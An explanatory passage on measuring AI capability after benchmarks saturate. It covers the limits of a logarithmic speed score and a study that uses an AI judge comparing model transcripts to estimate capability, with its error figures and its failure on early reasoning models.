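The remedy works only for tasks with a quantity to measure. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, 18 of 89 tasks compare a quantity with a threshold, but Dong and colleagues found no such tasks in samples from three other agent benchmarks. The remedy also helps little where few runs beat the reference, as on METR's tasks, where only 3.7% do. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the new score separated the top ten into fewer tiers than the ordinary medals did.

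Having more room for scores to rise also doesn't settle whether progress is linear. The score is logarithmic, so each doubling of speed adds the same amount, and a straight line would mean exponential growth in speed. These scores will also flatten eventually, because a program can run only so fast on given hardware.

### Reading the transcripts of a saturated test

When a task offers nothing to measure beyond a correct answer, the model's working may still contain information about its capability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study from LASR Labs and several other institutions, tests whether transcripts of a model's reasoning, messages and tool use can reveal its capability when all its answers are correct.

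The team recreated saturation with past data. It grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group to predict the next. For each prediction, the saturated test consisted of the questions that the three strongest models in the older group all answered correctly. The team used the remaining, harder questions to estimate the newer models' true capability with item response theory. The prediction methods received only correct answers to the easy questions.

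In the best method, an AI judge compared transcripts from two models at a time and assessed which showed more capability. The team calibrated these comparisons on the older models, whose capability it already knew. Across 16 newer models and four fields, the mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. That is a 5.3-fold reduction, but the typical error, which is the square root, fell by only a little more than half, from about 1.2 to 0.5. The baseline was also easy to beat because it gave every new model the average capability of the older group, which amounts to assuming no progress.

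The improvement over the baseline was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics. Simpler methods, such as scoring one transcript at a time or counting features such as length, did worse. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts made the errors three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science. Companies usually hide the reasoning of their best models, but even without that reasoning, the judge beat the baseline for all six closed models the team tested on coding.

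The method failed on the first reasoning models, in early 2025. The judge underestimated their mathematical capability by 2.1 to 3.0 units, and the mean squared error was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for other models from the same months. Hiding the reasoning only about halved the error. Anyone using transcripts to track progress in mathematics would have missed much of the jump that reasoning models brought. For now, the method is better suited to comparing models of a familiar kind than to detecting a change of pace, and it still needs harder questions to calibrate each new generation.
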